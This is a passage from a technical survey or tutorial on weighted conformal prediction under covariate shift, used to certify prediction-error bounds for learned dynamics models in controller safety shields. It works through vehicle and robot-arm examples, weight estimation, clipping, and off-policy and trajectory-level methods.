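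Ordinary coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n+1) when there are no ties. Tibshirani and colleagues note that weighted coverage has no comparable limit without further conditions, because a single point can hold a large share of the weight. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, removes the excess by randomising. For the query in B with 40 points, Li's rule would return the infinite set one time in ten and otherwise use the largest of the four B errors. Coverage averages exactly 90% over calibration sets, queries and the random draw. However, the same state and action can get a finite margin on one attempt and an infinite one on the next, which few engineers would want in a shield.

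Pournaderi proposes computing the weights from only part of the input. Weighting reduces n calibration points to an effective sample size of roughly n divided by the average squared weight. In the crossing example, weights that distinguish crossing from staying have an average square of 3.7, so 99 points have an effective sample size of about 27. Weights based on the region alone have an average square of 2.8, which raises it to about 36. Ignoring the rest of the input doesn't hurt coverage here, because the error depends only on the region. In Pournaderi's simulation, reducing the input to one well-chosen dimension cut the share of infinite sets from 37.8% to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3%.

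### An unchanged transition law

Weighting changes how much each input counts, but not what followed it in the recordings. If rain makes region B more slippery, so that errors there are uniform between 0 and 4 rather than 0 and 3, the threshold of 2.4 covers only 60% of them, and overall coverage falls to 80%. If the vehicle visits the same states and takes the same actions as in dry weather, the weights stay the same despite the rain.

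The distribution of outcomes given the inputs used for the weights must also be the same in calibration and deployment. The pedestrian example failed this condition, and Pournaderi shows that dropping part of the input can also make it fail. In the example, two inputs are equally common in calibration and lead to outcomes centred on 0 and on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, but only the first input occurs in deployment. If the reduced input does not distinguish the two, the likelihood ratio is 1 even though the distribution of outcomes has changed by 0.43 in total variation. Leaving out part of the input is therefore safe only when that part has no bearing on the errors, or when its distribution given the rest does not change.

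### Calibration data wherever the deployed controller goes

Any set of states and actions that has positive probability under the deployed controller must also have positive probability under the behaviour controller, a condition called overlap, or absolute continuity. If the behaviour controller never entered B, the likelihood ratio there would not exist. Calibrating on A alone would then give a threshold of 0.9, which covers 90% of errors in A and 30% in B, or 60% overall.

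The requirement applies in only one direction, so the behaviour controller may visit places that the deployed controller avoids. Those transitions get a weight of zero. The ratio also doesn't need an upper bound, as Pournaderi notes, so coverage holds even when some weights are very large. But the sets may then be infinite most of the time, so in practice an engineer needs much more overlap than the theorem requires.

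### Deterministic controllers and continuous actions

Many planners are deterministic and always choose the same action in a given state. If the behaviour controller's actions come from a continuous distribution, a deterministic deployed controller violates the overlap condition in every state, even if it chooses the most typical action in the recordings.

Suppose the behaviour controller's steering angle is normally distributed around a command, with a standard deviation of 5°, and the deployed controller steers at exactly that command. The behaviour controller has probability 0 of choosing any single angle exactly. So, with probability 1, no recorded angle matches the deployed controller's, and every calibration transition has a weight of zero, leaving only the share at infinity.

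If the deployed controller has a small amount of noise, the ratio exists but is too large to be useful. With a standard deviation of 0.05°, the action ratio at the commanded angle is 5/0.05 = 100. Even if the occupancy ratio is 1, a 90% target then requires about 900 calibration points for the threshold to be finite. With noise of 0.005°, it requires 9,000. If both throttle and steering are a hundred times less noisy than in the recordings, the ratio is 10,000 and the requirement rises to 90,000 points. The required number grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

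Deterministic controllers are impossible to handle when actions are continuous, but easy when actions are discrete. *Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (2022) describes a method that draws an action from the new controller in each recorded state and keeps only the recordings whose actual action matches. The retained outcomes have the correct distribution given the state if the new controller is deterministic or the old one chose uniformly among the actions. Weights are still needed to correct for differences in the distribution of states.

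Rounding the recorded angles to whole degrees would produce matches, with about 8% of recordings falling in the most common one-degree bin. But the recordings in a bin have angles from across it, and the deployed controller uses only one. The rounded input therefore no longer determines the outcome's distribution, which is Pournaderi's two-input problem again. If the error changes only slightly within a degree, so does the coverage, but showing this requires an assumption about the dynamics that is not part of the conformal theorem.

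The engineer could instead add noise to the deployed controller that matches the noise in the recordings. If both controllers give the same command and their noise has a standard deviation of 5°, the action ratio is 1. Matching the noise works less well when the commands differ. By Pournaderi's formula for shifted normal distributions, if the commands differ by 2.5 standard deviations, here 12.5°, 500 calibration points count for about as much as one.

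Another option is to let the behaviour controller use the deployed controller's exact action in, say, 5% of steps during data collection. Those steps have an action ratio of 20, and getting a finite threshold takes about 180 calibration points. This works only if the deployed controller exists before data collection starts.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton et al., 2022) requires overlap between outcomes instead of actions. The method predicts the outcome from the state alone, assumes that both controllers face the same distribution of states, and weights each recording by how much more likely its outcome is under the new controller. If the physics are noisy enough for different steering angles to lead to the same next position, the ratio can exist even for a deterministic controller. But computing the ratio requires the probability of each outcome given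 the state and action. For a vehicle, this probability is given by K, which the learned dynamics model only approximates.

### Known weights

The engineer knows π_t, and can record π_b during data collection if the behaviour controller is randomised on purpose, but has to estimate the occupancies. If the engineer expects the deployed controller to spend 25% of its steps in B but it actually spends 50%, the threshold will be 1.8 instead of 2.4, and coverage will be 80%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by half the average absolute error in the weights, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the weights get worse.

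### A controller fixed independently of the calibration sample

These weights fail under feedback covariate shift, where the controller depends on the calibration data. The shuffling argument applies the same function w to each of the n+1 possible choices of the new transition. With feedback, each choice leaves a different calibration set, which would have produced a different controller and therefore a different w, so the common factor no longer cancels in the same way.

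Suppose the controller uses the weighted threshold of 2.4 as its safety margin. With this margin, a lane in A becomes too narrow to use, and the detour raises the share of steps in B from 50% to 80%. The threshold still covers all errors in A and 80% of those in B, so overall coverage falls to 84%. Recomputing the weights for the new share gives a threshold of 2.625, but using it as the margin may change the route again.

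## What is left of the guarantee when the weights are estimated?

The two-region example used a weight of 0.556 for region A and 5 for region B. Each weight is a ratio of probabilities that the engineer usually doesn't know. A common way to estimate these ratios is to train a classifier to guess which of the two controllers an input came from.

### From a classifier to a ratio

The engineer mixes equal numbers of inputs (states and actions) from the behaviour controller and the deployed controller, then trains a classifier to output h(x), the probability that input x came from the deployed controller. Region B has 50 deployed inputs for every 10 behaviour inputs, so an ideal classifier outputs 5/6 there. The weight for B is the odds, 5/6 divided by 1/6, which is 5. Region A has 50 deployed inputs for every 90 behaviour inputs, so its weight is 50/90, or about 0.556.

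If a share ρ of the mixed inputs comes from the deployed controller, Bayes' rule gives the weight for an ideal classifier as

w(x) = [(1 − ρ)/ρ] × [h(x)/(1 − h(x))]

The first factor is the same for every input, so it cancels in the weighted quantile. The classifier needs no next states, only inputs.

### The cost of wrong weights

A real classifier is not ideal, so its weights ŵ will be somewhat wrong. Mittal and Gupta bound the damage with a short argument. Weights that are wrong for the true deployment law P_t are still exactly right for some other law, P̂_t, which comes from multiplying the calibration law P_b by ŵ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the engineer fitted the weights on data separate from the calibration set, the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies to P̂_t and gives coverage of at least 1 − α under that law. For any given calibration set, the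 probability that the next state falls inside the prediction set differs between P̂_t and P_t by at most their total variation distance. Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(P_t, P̂_t)

Suppose again that the engineer's weights assume 25% of steps are in B when the true share is 50%. The distance is 0.25, so the bound guarantees 65% coverage, while actual coverage is 80%. The bound is lower because it allows for the worst case, in which the misplaced 25% of steps move from transitions the threshold always covers to transitions it never covers. Here those steps move from A, where the threshold of 1.8 covers everything, to B, where it covers 60%, so coverage falls by 0.25 × 40 = 10 percentage points.

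*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) replaces the total variation distance with a smaller number, the largest gap between the score distributions under the two laws. In the example this gap is 16.7 points, which raises the bound to about 73% for a large calibration set. Mistakes in the weights don't reduce coverage if they are unrelated to the size of the model's errors. In a simulation with five input variables, one crude estimate of the ratio gave a law 19% away from the true one in total variation, but the score distributions differed by only 0.3%. Close to half of the calibration sets still gave at least 90% coverage, about as many as with the true weights.

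Neither bound is a certificate, because the engineer doesn't know P_t. As Pournaderi points out, the calibration data and the estimated weights look the same whether the deployment law is P_t or P̂_t, so nobody can measure the gap from them alone.

An engineer who can put limits on the weights is better off. Suppose the share of steps in B is known to lie between 40% and 60%. The weight is then between 0.444 and 0.667 in A, and between 4 and 6 in B. Pournaderi's rule for this case gives scores at or below a candidate threshold their lowest possible weight and scores above it their highest, then selects the smallest threshold at which the lower group has at least 90% of the total weight. Here that threshold is 2.59, which covers 93% of errors if the true share is 50% and 92% if it is 60%.

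### From classifier error to coverage

Mittal and Gupta also give a bound in terms of the classifier's log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer. Regret is the amount by which this loss exceeds the ideal classifier's. If the engineer restricts the classifier's outputs to between γ and 1 − γ, then

average |w − ŵ| ≤ [1/(ργ)] × √(regret/2)

where the average is over behaviour inputs. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus the right-hand side.

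Let η be the ideal classifier's output. The error in the weight at one input is proportional to |η − h| / ((1 − η)(1 − h)). Averaging over behaviour inputs instead of the mixture cancels the factor 1 − η, and 1/(1 − h) is at most 1/γ. Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared gap between η and h at each input by half the excess log loss there.

The bound explains why a better classifier gives better coverage, but it is too loose to certify much. With an equal mix and γ = 0.05, the bound allows a coverage loss of 25 percentage points even when the regret is only 0.00008. Guaranteeing a coverage loss of at most one point requires a regret of about one ten-millionth. The engineer doesn't know the ideal classifier's loss either, so the regret also needs a bound. Someone choosing among 1,000 classifiers, one of them ideal, would need more than a trillion inputs to guarantee a coverage loss of at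 most ten points with 95% confidence, according to the finite-sample formula in the paper's appendix.

### The robot-arm experiment

Mittal and Gupta tested learned weights on DINO-WM, a published dynamics model that takes two camera frames and a seven-number arm movement and predicts the features an image encoder will extract from the next frame. They left the model unchanged and scored each prediction by the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual features. The 192 transitions came from 15 recordings of a physical Franka arm picking, pushing and folding things.

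They ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved and scaled the ranks to a number g between −1 and 1. Calibration drew each transition with probability proportional to e^(−λg), and deployment with probability proportional to e^(λg). Raising λ therefore makes calibration favour small movements and deployment favour large ones. At the strongest shift, λ = 1.5, the true weights range from 0.05 to 20. Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws, 10,000 test draws and a logistic regression fitted to a separate sample from both laws. The results for a 90% target were:

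| Shift λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Learned weights did as well as true ones at every shift strength. At the strongest shift, the distribution they implied was within 0.9% of the deployment distribution in total variation, so the first bound guaranteed 89.1% coverage. The regret bound guaranteed 66.5%. The learned weights raised the average threshold from 0.94 to 1.28 and never produced an infinite prediction set.

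The conditions were nearly ideal. The shift was along one known feature, which the researchers gave to the classifier. The logarithm of the true ratio was linear in g, the form that logistic regression fits. Calibration and test draws came from the same 192 transitions, so the overlap condition held automatically and most test transitions had also appeared in calibration. No controller ran in a loop, and the arm reached no new states. The results show that an engineer who knows which feature has shifted can learn the weights well, but not that anyone can do so for a new controller whose effect on the states is unknown.

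### Effective sample size

The last column of the table is the effective sample size. For weights that average 1, it is n divided by the average squared weight, as before. In general, it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one point has all the weight. For the two-region vehicle, whose squared weights average 2.8, it is 36% of n.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this formula as a popular heuristic, and it can be quite inaccurate. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives how much coverage varies between large calibration sets, which depends on where the misses happen as well as on the weights. With 1,000 points from the two-region vehicle, the heuristic's effective sample size of 360 suggests a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The exact formula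 gives 2.1, equivalent to only 210 equally weighted points. Coverage varies more than the heuristic suggests because every error above the 2.4 threshold is in B, where each point has a weight of 5.

The largest weight alone is an even worse guide. In an example from Pournaderi's earlier paper, a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of the deployment population has a weight of 21, but the effective sample size is about 83% of n.

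Estimated weights can give steadier coverage than the true ones. Suppose only 8 of 100 calibration points happen to come from B. The true weights then give B 44% of the total weight instead of 50%. If an engineer knows the deployed share and estimates the ratio from those same 100 inputs, each B point gets a weight of 6.25, which restores B's total to 50%. Pournaderi proves an effect of this kind for ratios with a known parametric form. In one example, where the inputs are normally distributed and only their mean shifts, estimated weights do better than the true ones once there are more deployment inputs than calibration points. But this is a large-sample result, and reusing the calibration inputs breaks the independence that the total variation bound requires.

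A large effective sample size is not evidence that the weights are correct. In the robot-arm experiment, using no weights at all keeps the effective sample size at 500, but coverage is 55%.

### Clipping

Clipping, which caps the largest weights, raises the effective sample size. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5 under the strongest shift, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125. But the capped weights correspond to a distribution 18.7% away from the deployment distribution in total variation, and coverage fell to 83.8%.

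*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) makes up for the loss by raising the coverage target. True weights average 1, so the amount a cap removes is 1 minus the average capped weight. Wang and Goel estimate this amount from behaviour inputs and add it to the target, with a small allowance for estimation error. They also apply the cap while fitting the ratio instead of afterwards, which makes the fit more stable.

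Capping the weights works well when very large weights are rare. In one example, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1 and its weight is 1/(2√x). Without a cap, the average squared weight is infinite, so the effective sample size, as a fraction of n, falls toward zero as n grows. A cap of 10 removes 2.5% of the weight, which raises a 90% target to 92.5%. The effective sample size is then about 54% of n.

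Clipping is not worthwhile for the two-region vehicle. A cap of 4.5 removes 5% of the weight but raises the effective sample size only from 36% of n to 39%. A cap of 3 removes 20%, so the target would have to be 110%, which no finite threshold can reach. The cap of 5 in the robot-arm experiment has the same problem, because it removes at least 18.7% and a 90% target can be raised by only 10 percentage points.

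Wang and Goel tested their method on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating on 20 locations and testing on 20 new ones, with a target coverage of 80%. Over 30 trials, its coverage stayed closer to the target than that of three other methods. With caps as high as 40 or 80, coverage was clearly too low. Their guarantee assumes that the true ratio belongs to the family of functions they fit. If it doesn't, there is a further loss that cannot be detected from the data.

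### Inputs with many dimensions

A camera image contains so many numbers that a flexible classifier may separate two controllers' images almost perfectly, perhaps by the lighting alone. Its outputs then approach 1 and the weights grow very large. With equal numbers of images from each controller, an output of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. Prinster and colleagues call ratio estimation ill-posed in high dimensions, and avoid it by using the controller to limit the ratio.

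The engineer could fit the ratio on a summary of the input instead. For image classifiers, *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) compares the raw input with two summaries, the classifier's internal features and its sorted class scores. The ratio for the raw input is unbiased but hard to estimate, while either summary makes estimation easier but may introduce bias. For a dynamics model, a good summary would contain whatever predicts the size of the error, as the movement size did for the robot arm.

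*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) estimates the weights without a classifier. It chooses capped weights so that the averages of many smooth functions over the weighted calibration inputs match their averages over the deployment inputs. In molecular-property tests, this method more than halved the coverage error of existing ones. The paper's bound on the coverage error has one part for the remaining mismatch and another proportional to 1/√ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size. The bound is weak, because at 95% confidence and an ESS of 73 the second part alone is 73 percentage points, and reducing it to five takes an ESS of about 15,500.

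They also offer a selective version, which sets aside deployment inputs that have too little calibration data nearby. The coverage guarantee then applies only to the inputs it keeps. A shield would have to treat the rest as uncertified, and these may well be the states the new controller was built to reach.

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, fit the threshold directly as a function of the input, without first estimating the ratio. They use the fact that, for any function f, the average of w × f over behaviour inputs equals the average of f over deployment inputs. The mean squared distance between f and w over behaviour inputs is therefore

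(average of f² over behaviour inputs) − 2 × (average of f over deployment inputs) + a constant

Neither average involves w, so both can be estimated from samples. Joshi and colleagues add these two terms to an ordinary quantile-regression loss to pull the threshold function towards a multiple of w. With unlimited data, coverage is correct if the family of functions is linear and contains the true ratio. The method therefore still relies on an assumption about the ratio's shape, although the engineer no longer estimates the ratio separately. In the wildlife test, its coverage came close to 80% on average but varied more from trial to trial than that of Wang and Goel's method.

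### Doubly robust methods

Doubly robust methods protect against mistakes in the estimated ratio by also fitting a model of G(q | s, a), the probability that the prediction error is at most q in state s under action a. Averaging this model over deployment inputs gives a first estimate of coverage. The calibration data are then used to correct that estimate by adding the weighted average difference between the outcome (1 for a covered error, 0 for a miss) and the prediction from the model of G. This correction averages to zero if the model of G is right, whatever the weights are, and it removes the model's mistakes if the weights are right.

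According to Joshi and colleagues, the product of the two estimation errors bounds the coverage error of these methods, so the bound is much smaller than either error when both are small. However, the coverage guarantee is only asymptotic. The two errors are also likely to be large in the same states, since both the weights and a model of G fitted to behaviour data are least reliable in states that the behaviour controller rarely visited.

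### Getting inputs from a controller that has not run

All of these methods need a sample of inputs from the deployed controller. In image classification, such inputs are often plentiful, and only the labels are hard to get. For a dynamics model, the label is the next state, which is observed a moment later without separate labeling. An engineer with a log of the deployed controller could therefore compute the model's prediction errors and calibrate on them directly.

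Weighting can still help if the log is short. Suppose the engineer has 20 independent steps from the deployed controller and a very large behaviour data set. If the engineer uses the 20 steps to estimate the share of steps in B and weights the behaviour data to match, the coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, compared with about six when calibrating on the 20 errors alone. Either way, the vehicle has to drive those 20 steps before the engineer has a valid bound.

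A simulator avoids that risk, but its errors affect the weights. In the earlier crossing example, the deployed controller takes the vehicle from A to B on 45% of its steps in A. If the simulated vehicle crosses on only 15% of those steps, the simulator predicts that the vehicle spends 25% of its time in B instead of 50%. This is the same wrong share as before, so real coverage is again 80%. The learned dynamics model could be used as the simulator, but it may be least accurate about how often the vehicle enters and leaves B, the region where the weights matter most.

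Taufiq and colleagues computed weights from a learned model of outcomes. The resulting intervals had more accurate coverage than intervals taken directly from the same model. They suggest that the model's errors matter less when the model is used only to compute the weights. But they studied single decisions, whereas in a simulated run an error at one step changes the states at all later steps.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have developed estimators of the occupancy ratio that need neither a simulator nor runs of the deployed controller. Mittal and Gupta point to a 2018 method by Liu and colleagues and to DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2019. Both methods rely on the balance condition that, in the long run, a controller must enter each region as often as it leaves.

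In 1,000 steps under the behaviour controller, the vehicle is in A for 900 steps and crosses to B on 45 of them. It is in B for 100 steps and crosses back on 45. Let ω_A and ω_B be the unknown occupancy ratios. The deployed controller crosses from A nine times as often, so each recorded crossing from A counts nine times. Crossings from B count once, because both controllers act the same there. For the deployed controller, the balance condition is then

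45 × 9 × ω_A = 45 × ω_B

so ω_B is nine times ω_A. The ratios must average 1 over the behaviour data, so 0.9ω_A + 0.1ω_B = 1. The solution is ω_A = 0.556 and ω_B = 5, the correct weights, and the deployed controller never had to run.

With continuous states, the engineer has to estimate a whole function instead of the two unknowns in the two-region case. This requires choosing a family of functions, and any error in the estimate still reduces coverage. The balance condition also describes the long-run mix of states (or, in DualDICE, a version that discounts later steps), which a short run may not reach. The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. The behaviour data must also overlap with what the deployed controller does, which still rules out deterministic planners with continuous actions. Mittal and Gupta did not try either estimator, so their experiment gives no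 evidence of how well conformal thresholds would work with occupancy ratios estimated this way.

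## Can weighting cover a whole trajectory?

Weighting can cover a whole trajectory in theory, and the weights are simpler than the one-step weights in that they do not involve the occupancies. In practice, it works only for short runs or when the deployed controller differs little from the behaviour controller. A rollout's weight is a product with one factor per step, and over many steps a few rollouts end up with nearly all the weight. The weight also depends on what happens during the new rollout, which is what the engineer is trying to predict.

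### The ratio for a rollout

Each data point is now a complete rollout, and its score is the largest prediction error at any step. Suppose a rollout τ starts in state s₀, drawn from a distribution ρ, and lasts T steps. Its probability under the behaviour controller is

P_b(τ) = ρ(s₀) × Π π_b(aₖ | sₖ) K(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ), multiplied over k = 0 to T − 1

Under the deployed controller, π_t replaces π_b and nothing else changes. Dividing one probability by the other cancels ρ and every K, which leaves

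w(τ) = Π π_t(aₖ | sₖ) / π_b(aₖ | sₖ)

The one-step weight needs an occupancy ratio because a single transition, unlike a rollout, doesn't show how the vehicle reached its state. In the crossing example, 4.5% of behaviour rollouts start in A and cross to B at the first step. Multiplying that share by the action ratio of 9 gives 40.5%. Adding the 5.5% that start in B and stay there, which keep a weight of 1, gives 46%, the deployed controller's share of B at the second step.

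The ratio needs no dynamics model, but it does need both controllers' action probabilities at every step. If a human drove the vehicle during data collection, the engineer has to estimate π_b, and the estimation errors multiply across steps. If the per-step ratio is 2% too high at every step in B, a rollout with 40 such steps gets 2.2 times too much weight relative to one that never enters B. If the behaviour controller could not have taken one of the actions, the ratio is undefined for the whole rollout, so deterministic planners with continuous actions are still ruled out.

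### Growth with the horizon

The weights average 1 over behaviour rollouts at any length, but their squares do not. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, give the formula for the simplest case. If the one-step ratios are independent and have the same distribution, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

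average of w(τ)² = (average squared ratio for one step)ᵀ

Suppose the steering angle has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5° under both controllers, and the deployed controller steers about 1.5° further left. The squared ratio then averages about 1.1 per step. Over 50 steps it averages 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The effective sample size is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, so for 1,000 rollouts it is 8 or 9.

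In the crossing example, the steps are not independent, because the ratio differs from 1 only in A. The average squared weight still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 per step.

| Steps | Average squared weight, 1.5° steering change | Worth of 1,000 rollouts | Average squared weight, crossing example | Worth of 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 909 | 4.0 | 248 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 621 | 34 | 29 |
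| 10 | 2.6 | 386 | 614 | about 2 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 149 | about 200,000 | about 1 |
| 50 | 117 | 8 or 9 | about 8 trillion | about 1 |

An engineer who can still adjust the deployed controller could limit the ratio by design, as Prinster and colleagues do for single decisions. If no action is ever more than β times as likely as before, the average squared weight over T steps is at most βᵀ. Keeping that bound below 4 over 50 steps requires a β of about 1.028, so no action could become more than 2.8% likelier, which leaves little room to improve the controller.

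### A weight that depends on the outcome

In the one-step case, the engineer knows the new state and action before the prediction, so the same weight and threshold apply to every possible next state. Before a rollout starts, the engineer knows only s₀. The weight depends on actions the vehicle hasn't taken yet, so each candidate rollout has its own weight and threshold.

Suppose the engineer has 1,000 five-step calibration rollouts from the crossing example, with a total weight of about 1,000, and the vehicle starts in A. A candidate that stays in A throughout has a weight of 0.07. This puts a negligible share of the total weight at infinity, so the candidate belongs to the prediction set if its largest error is below the weighted 90% quantile of the calibration scores. A candidate that crosses to B, returns, crosses again and stays there has a weight of 81. This puts 7.5% of the total weight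 at infinity and raises the threshold to the weighted 97.3% quantile of the calibration scores. A candidate that crosses at every step has a weight of 729, or 42% of the new total. Its threshold is infinite, so it belongs to the set however large the model's errors are.

Such a set is of little use to a planner. The planner needs a single margin around the predicted path before the vehicle moves, but here the margin depends on where the vehicle will go.

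### Off-policy conformal prediction

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a controller a policy. Off-policy prediction means predicting the results of one policy from data collected under another. Conformal off-policy prediction began with single decisions. Taufiq and colleagues predict one number, such as how relevant a user will find a recommended website, so for each new state they can test a grid of 100 possible outcomes, each against its own threshold, and keep those that pass.

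In a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration points and a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered only 85% at the largest shift. Weighted intervals covered 91% and were about 11% wider. On real website data, the ordinary sets overcovered, at up to 96%, while the weighted sets stayed at about 90%.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extended this to runs of many steps. The method predicts a run's total reward from its starting state, so the outcome is still one number. Each weight is the product of action ratios, averaged over all behaviour runs with the same starting state and total reward. Averaging evens out the weights because many different action sequences lead to the same total. The same averaging would work for a rollout's largest prediction error, and the engineer would then have to test only candidate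 error sizes, not whole paths.

But those averages have to be estimated. Foffano and colleagues tested their method on a simulated warehouse with room for ten items, where a controller decides each day how many to order. The behaviour controller and the deployed controller followed the same optimal rule, except that the behaviour controller ordered a random quantity 40% of the time and the deployed one did so between 15% and 65% of the time. At either end of that range, the squared ratio averages 1.22 per step, which compounds to about 56 over 20 steps and about 3,200 over 40.

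With 20 steps and a 90% target, the conformal intervals kept their coverage across the whole range. With 40 steps, a comparison method that used the same weights without the conformal step kept its coverage only when the two controllers were nearly identical. Even with 20 steps, the paper's formula requires more than a hundred million runs for every pair of start and total to guarantee accurate weights at the 65% end. The researchers also considered training a neural network to predict the weights, but warn that on long runs it tends to learn to output zero, because nearly all the products are close to zero and a few are enormous.

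Computing a safety margin requires the path itself. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) aims to bound that path when one agent changes its controller and the others react to it. The method adds the changed agent's actions to the predicted outcome, which makes the weight an exact product of known action probabilities. The other agents' unknown controllers cancel out, as does the physics. The method then drops the actions and keeps the region of paths.

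Their largest outcome is a list of 72 numbers, the positions of three agents in two dimensions over 12 steps. A grid with 100 values for each number would have 10¹⁴⁴ points. They avoid the grid by finding the largest weight of any path in the prediction set and using it for every candidate, which gives a region with a single radius. The threshold rises with the weight, so this region contains the whole prediction set.

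They sample paths from a learned simulator to find that largest weight, and if the search misses it, the region is too small. In their simulation of three cooperating particles, the regions met the 95% coverage target until the shift reached the middle of the tested range. Beyond that, coverage fell below the target, but by far less than with ordinary conformal prediction, which lost up to 20 percentage points across the experiments. At most 6.6% of test cases had unbounded regions.

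The second test was a simulated race between three cars, with predictions four steps ahead. At the largest reported shift, weighted regions covered 95.5% and ordinary ones 93.0%. The weighted regions were about 6% larger in radius than regions calibrated on the deployed controller's own runs. Kuipers and colleagues left out the results for larger shifts, where the regions can become unbounded.

A better search might not give a better region. In the five-step crossing example, an exact search from a start in A would always find the path with a weight of 729. Every region would then be infinite unless the engineer had at least about 6,600 calibration rollouts. With fewer rollouts, the region is finite only if the search misses such paths.

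### Shorter segments

Gan, Lu and colleagues avoid the long product in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) by cutting the recordings into segments of k steps, with k between one and five in their main experiments. Each segment's weight is the ratio for its first state times k action ratios. They draw segments at random in proportion to these weights and compute an ordinary quantile from the draw. They reject the usual weighted method because it needs the weight of the new run, whose later states are still unknown. The drawback is that their coverage guarantee is only asymptotic.

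They also predict total discounted reward, using a learned model to estimate the rewards after step k. That model's error contributes one part of their bound on the coverage loss. With their discount factor of 0.8, raising k from one to five reduces this part by about a third but makes the weights harder to estimate. Coverage stayed near the 90% target for every k they tried, and the intervals grew longer with k. However, they tested only mild changes of controller. In their two-state example, the squared ratio averages about 1.05 per step, or 1.3 over five steps.

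A safety bound cannot discount the future in this way, since a collision at step 40 is as bad as one at step 4. Short segments help if the bound only has to cover the next few steps, for instance because the vehicle replans every ten. With the 1.5° steering change, 1,000 ten-step segments from separate rollouts still have an effective sample size of 386. But every segment after the first starts wherever the deployed controller has taken the vehicle, so the engineer has to estimate an occupancy ratio again.

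### Keeping only the rollouts that match

*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* avoids the outcome-dependent weight by discarding data. It extends action matching from single actions to whole rollouts, keeping a rollout only if the drawn action matches the recorded one at every step. Because both controllers are random, it draws each action with probability proportional to π_t/π_b instead of from the deployed controller. The remaining rollouts are then distributed as if the deployed controller had produced them, except for their mix of starting states. Weights that depend only on the starting state correct this mix, so one quantile is enough. When the behaviour controller's probabilities are known, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size.

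With two actions, however, the method keeps only half of the rollouts at each step, even if the two controllers are identical. In the paper's test with five decisions, that leaves about 16 of 500 calibration rollouts, though coverage was generally close to the target. After 20 steps, fewer than one in a million would remain. The paper also describes two variants that reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. One keeps every rollout and weights it, and the other repeats the random draw many times and combines the intervals.

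Matching works much better when the deployed controller is deterministic, the actions are discrete and the behaviour controller usually made the same choice. If the two agree on 95% of steps, 36% of 20-step rollouts and 8% of 50-step rollouts match throughout.

### Adding up one-step bounds

For long runs, the engineer can go back to one-step weights and allow a failure probability of α/T per step. This bound only has to hold for a randomly chosen step of a deployed rollout, because the expected number of misses in a run is then at most T × α/T = α. The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most α.

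The data requirement now grows in proportion to T. If a 20-step run is allowed 10% miscoverage in total, each step is allowed 0.5%, and the calibration weights must total 199 times the weight of the query. In B, where the query's weight is about 5, this takes roughly 1,000 transitions from separate rollouts. A 50-step run takes about 2,500. At 20 steps, a thousand whole rollouts weighted by the product would be equivalent to about one unweighted rollout.

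The threshold for 20 steps is about 2.97, which is workable here because errors cannot exceed 3. If very large errors are possible but rare, a bound that fails once in 200 steps may be so wide that the planner can't find a route.

This approach also needs the occupancy ratio again, and errors in the ratio can now add up over all T steps. If the estimated weights are off by 1% in total variation, the one-step bound loses at most one percentage point, but the bound for a 20-step run can lose 20. The actual loss may be smaller. If the engineer believes that 25% of steps are in B when the true share is 50%, the threshold falls only to 2.94. Each step then fails 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, and the guarantee for the run drops from 90% to 80%.

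So the product of action ratios suits short runs of randomised controllers whose action probabilities were logged, and one-step bounds suit long runs where the occupancies are easy to estimate. If the deployed controller already exists and is safe enough to try, the engineer can avoid this choice by using it for 5% of the calibration rollouts, each run entirely under its control. As with single actions, no weight then exceeds 20, whatever the length of the run, so about 180 rollouts are enough for a finite threshold. But about nine of those come from the deployed controller, and those nine are enough for a finite threshold without weights.

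## What if the controller depends on the calibration data?

The weights in the last three sections assume that nobody used the calibration data to build the deployed controller. A shield that uses the threshold as its safety margin breaks this assumption, so ordinary likelihood-ratio weights are no longer exact.

### A second calibration set

In the earlier case, a margin of 2.4 closes a lane in region A, and the detour raises the share of steps in region B to 80%. If the engineer freezes that controller, including its margin, and calibrates on a second, unused set of transitions from the behaviour controller, the problem is ordinary covariate shift again, with weights of 0.222 in A and 8 in B. The weighted threshold of 2.625 is then a valid error bound, but the controller still drives with a margin of 2.4, which is smaller than that bound.

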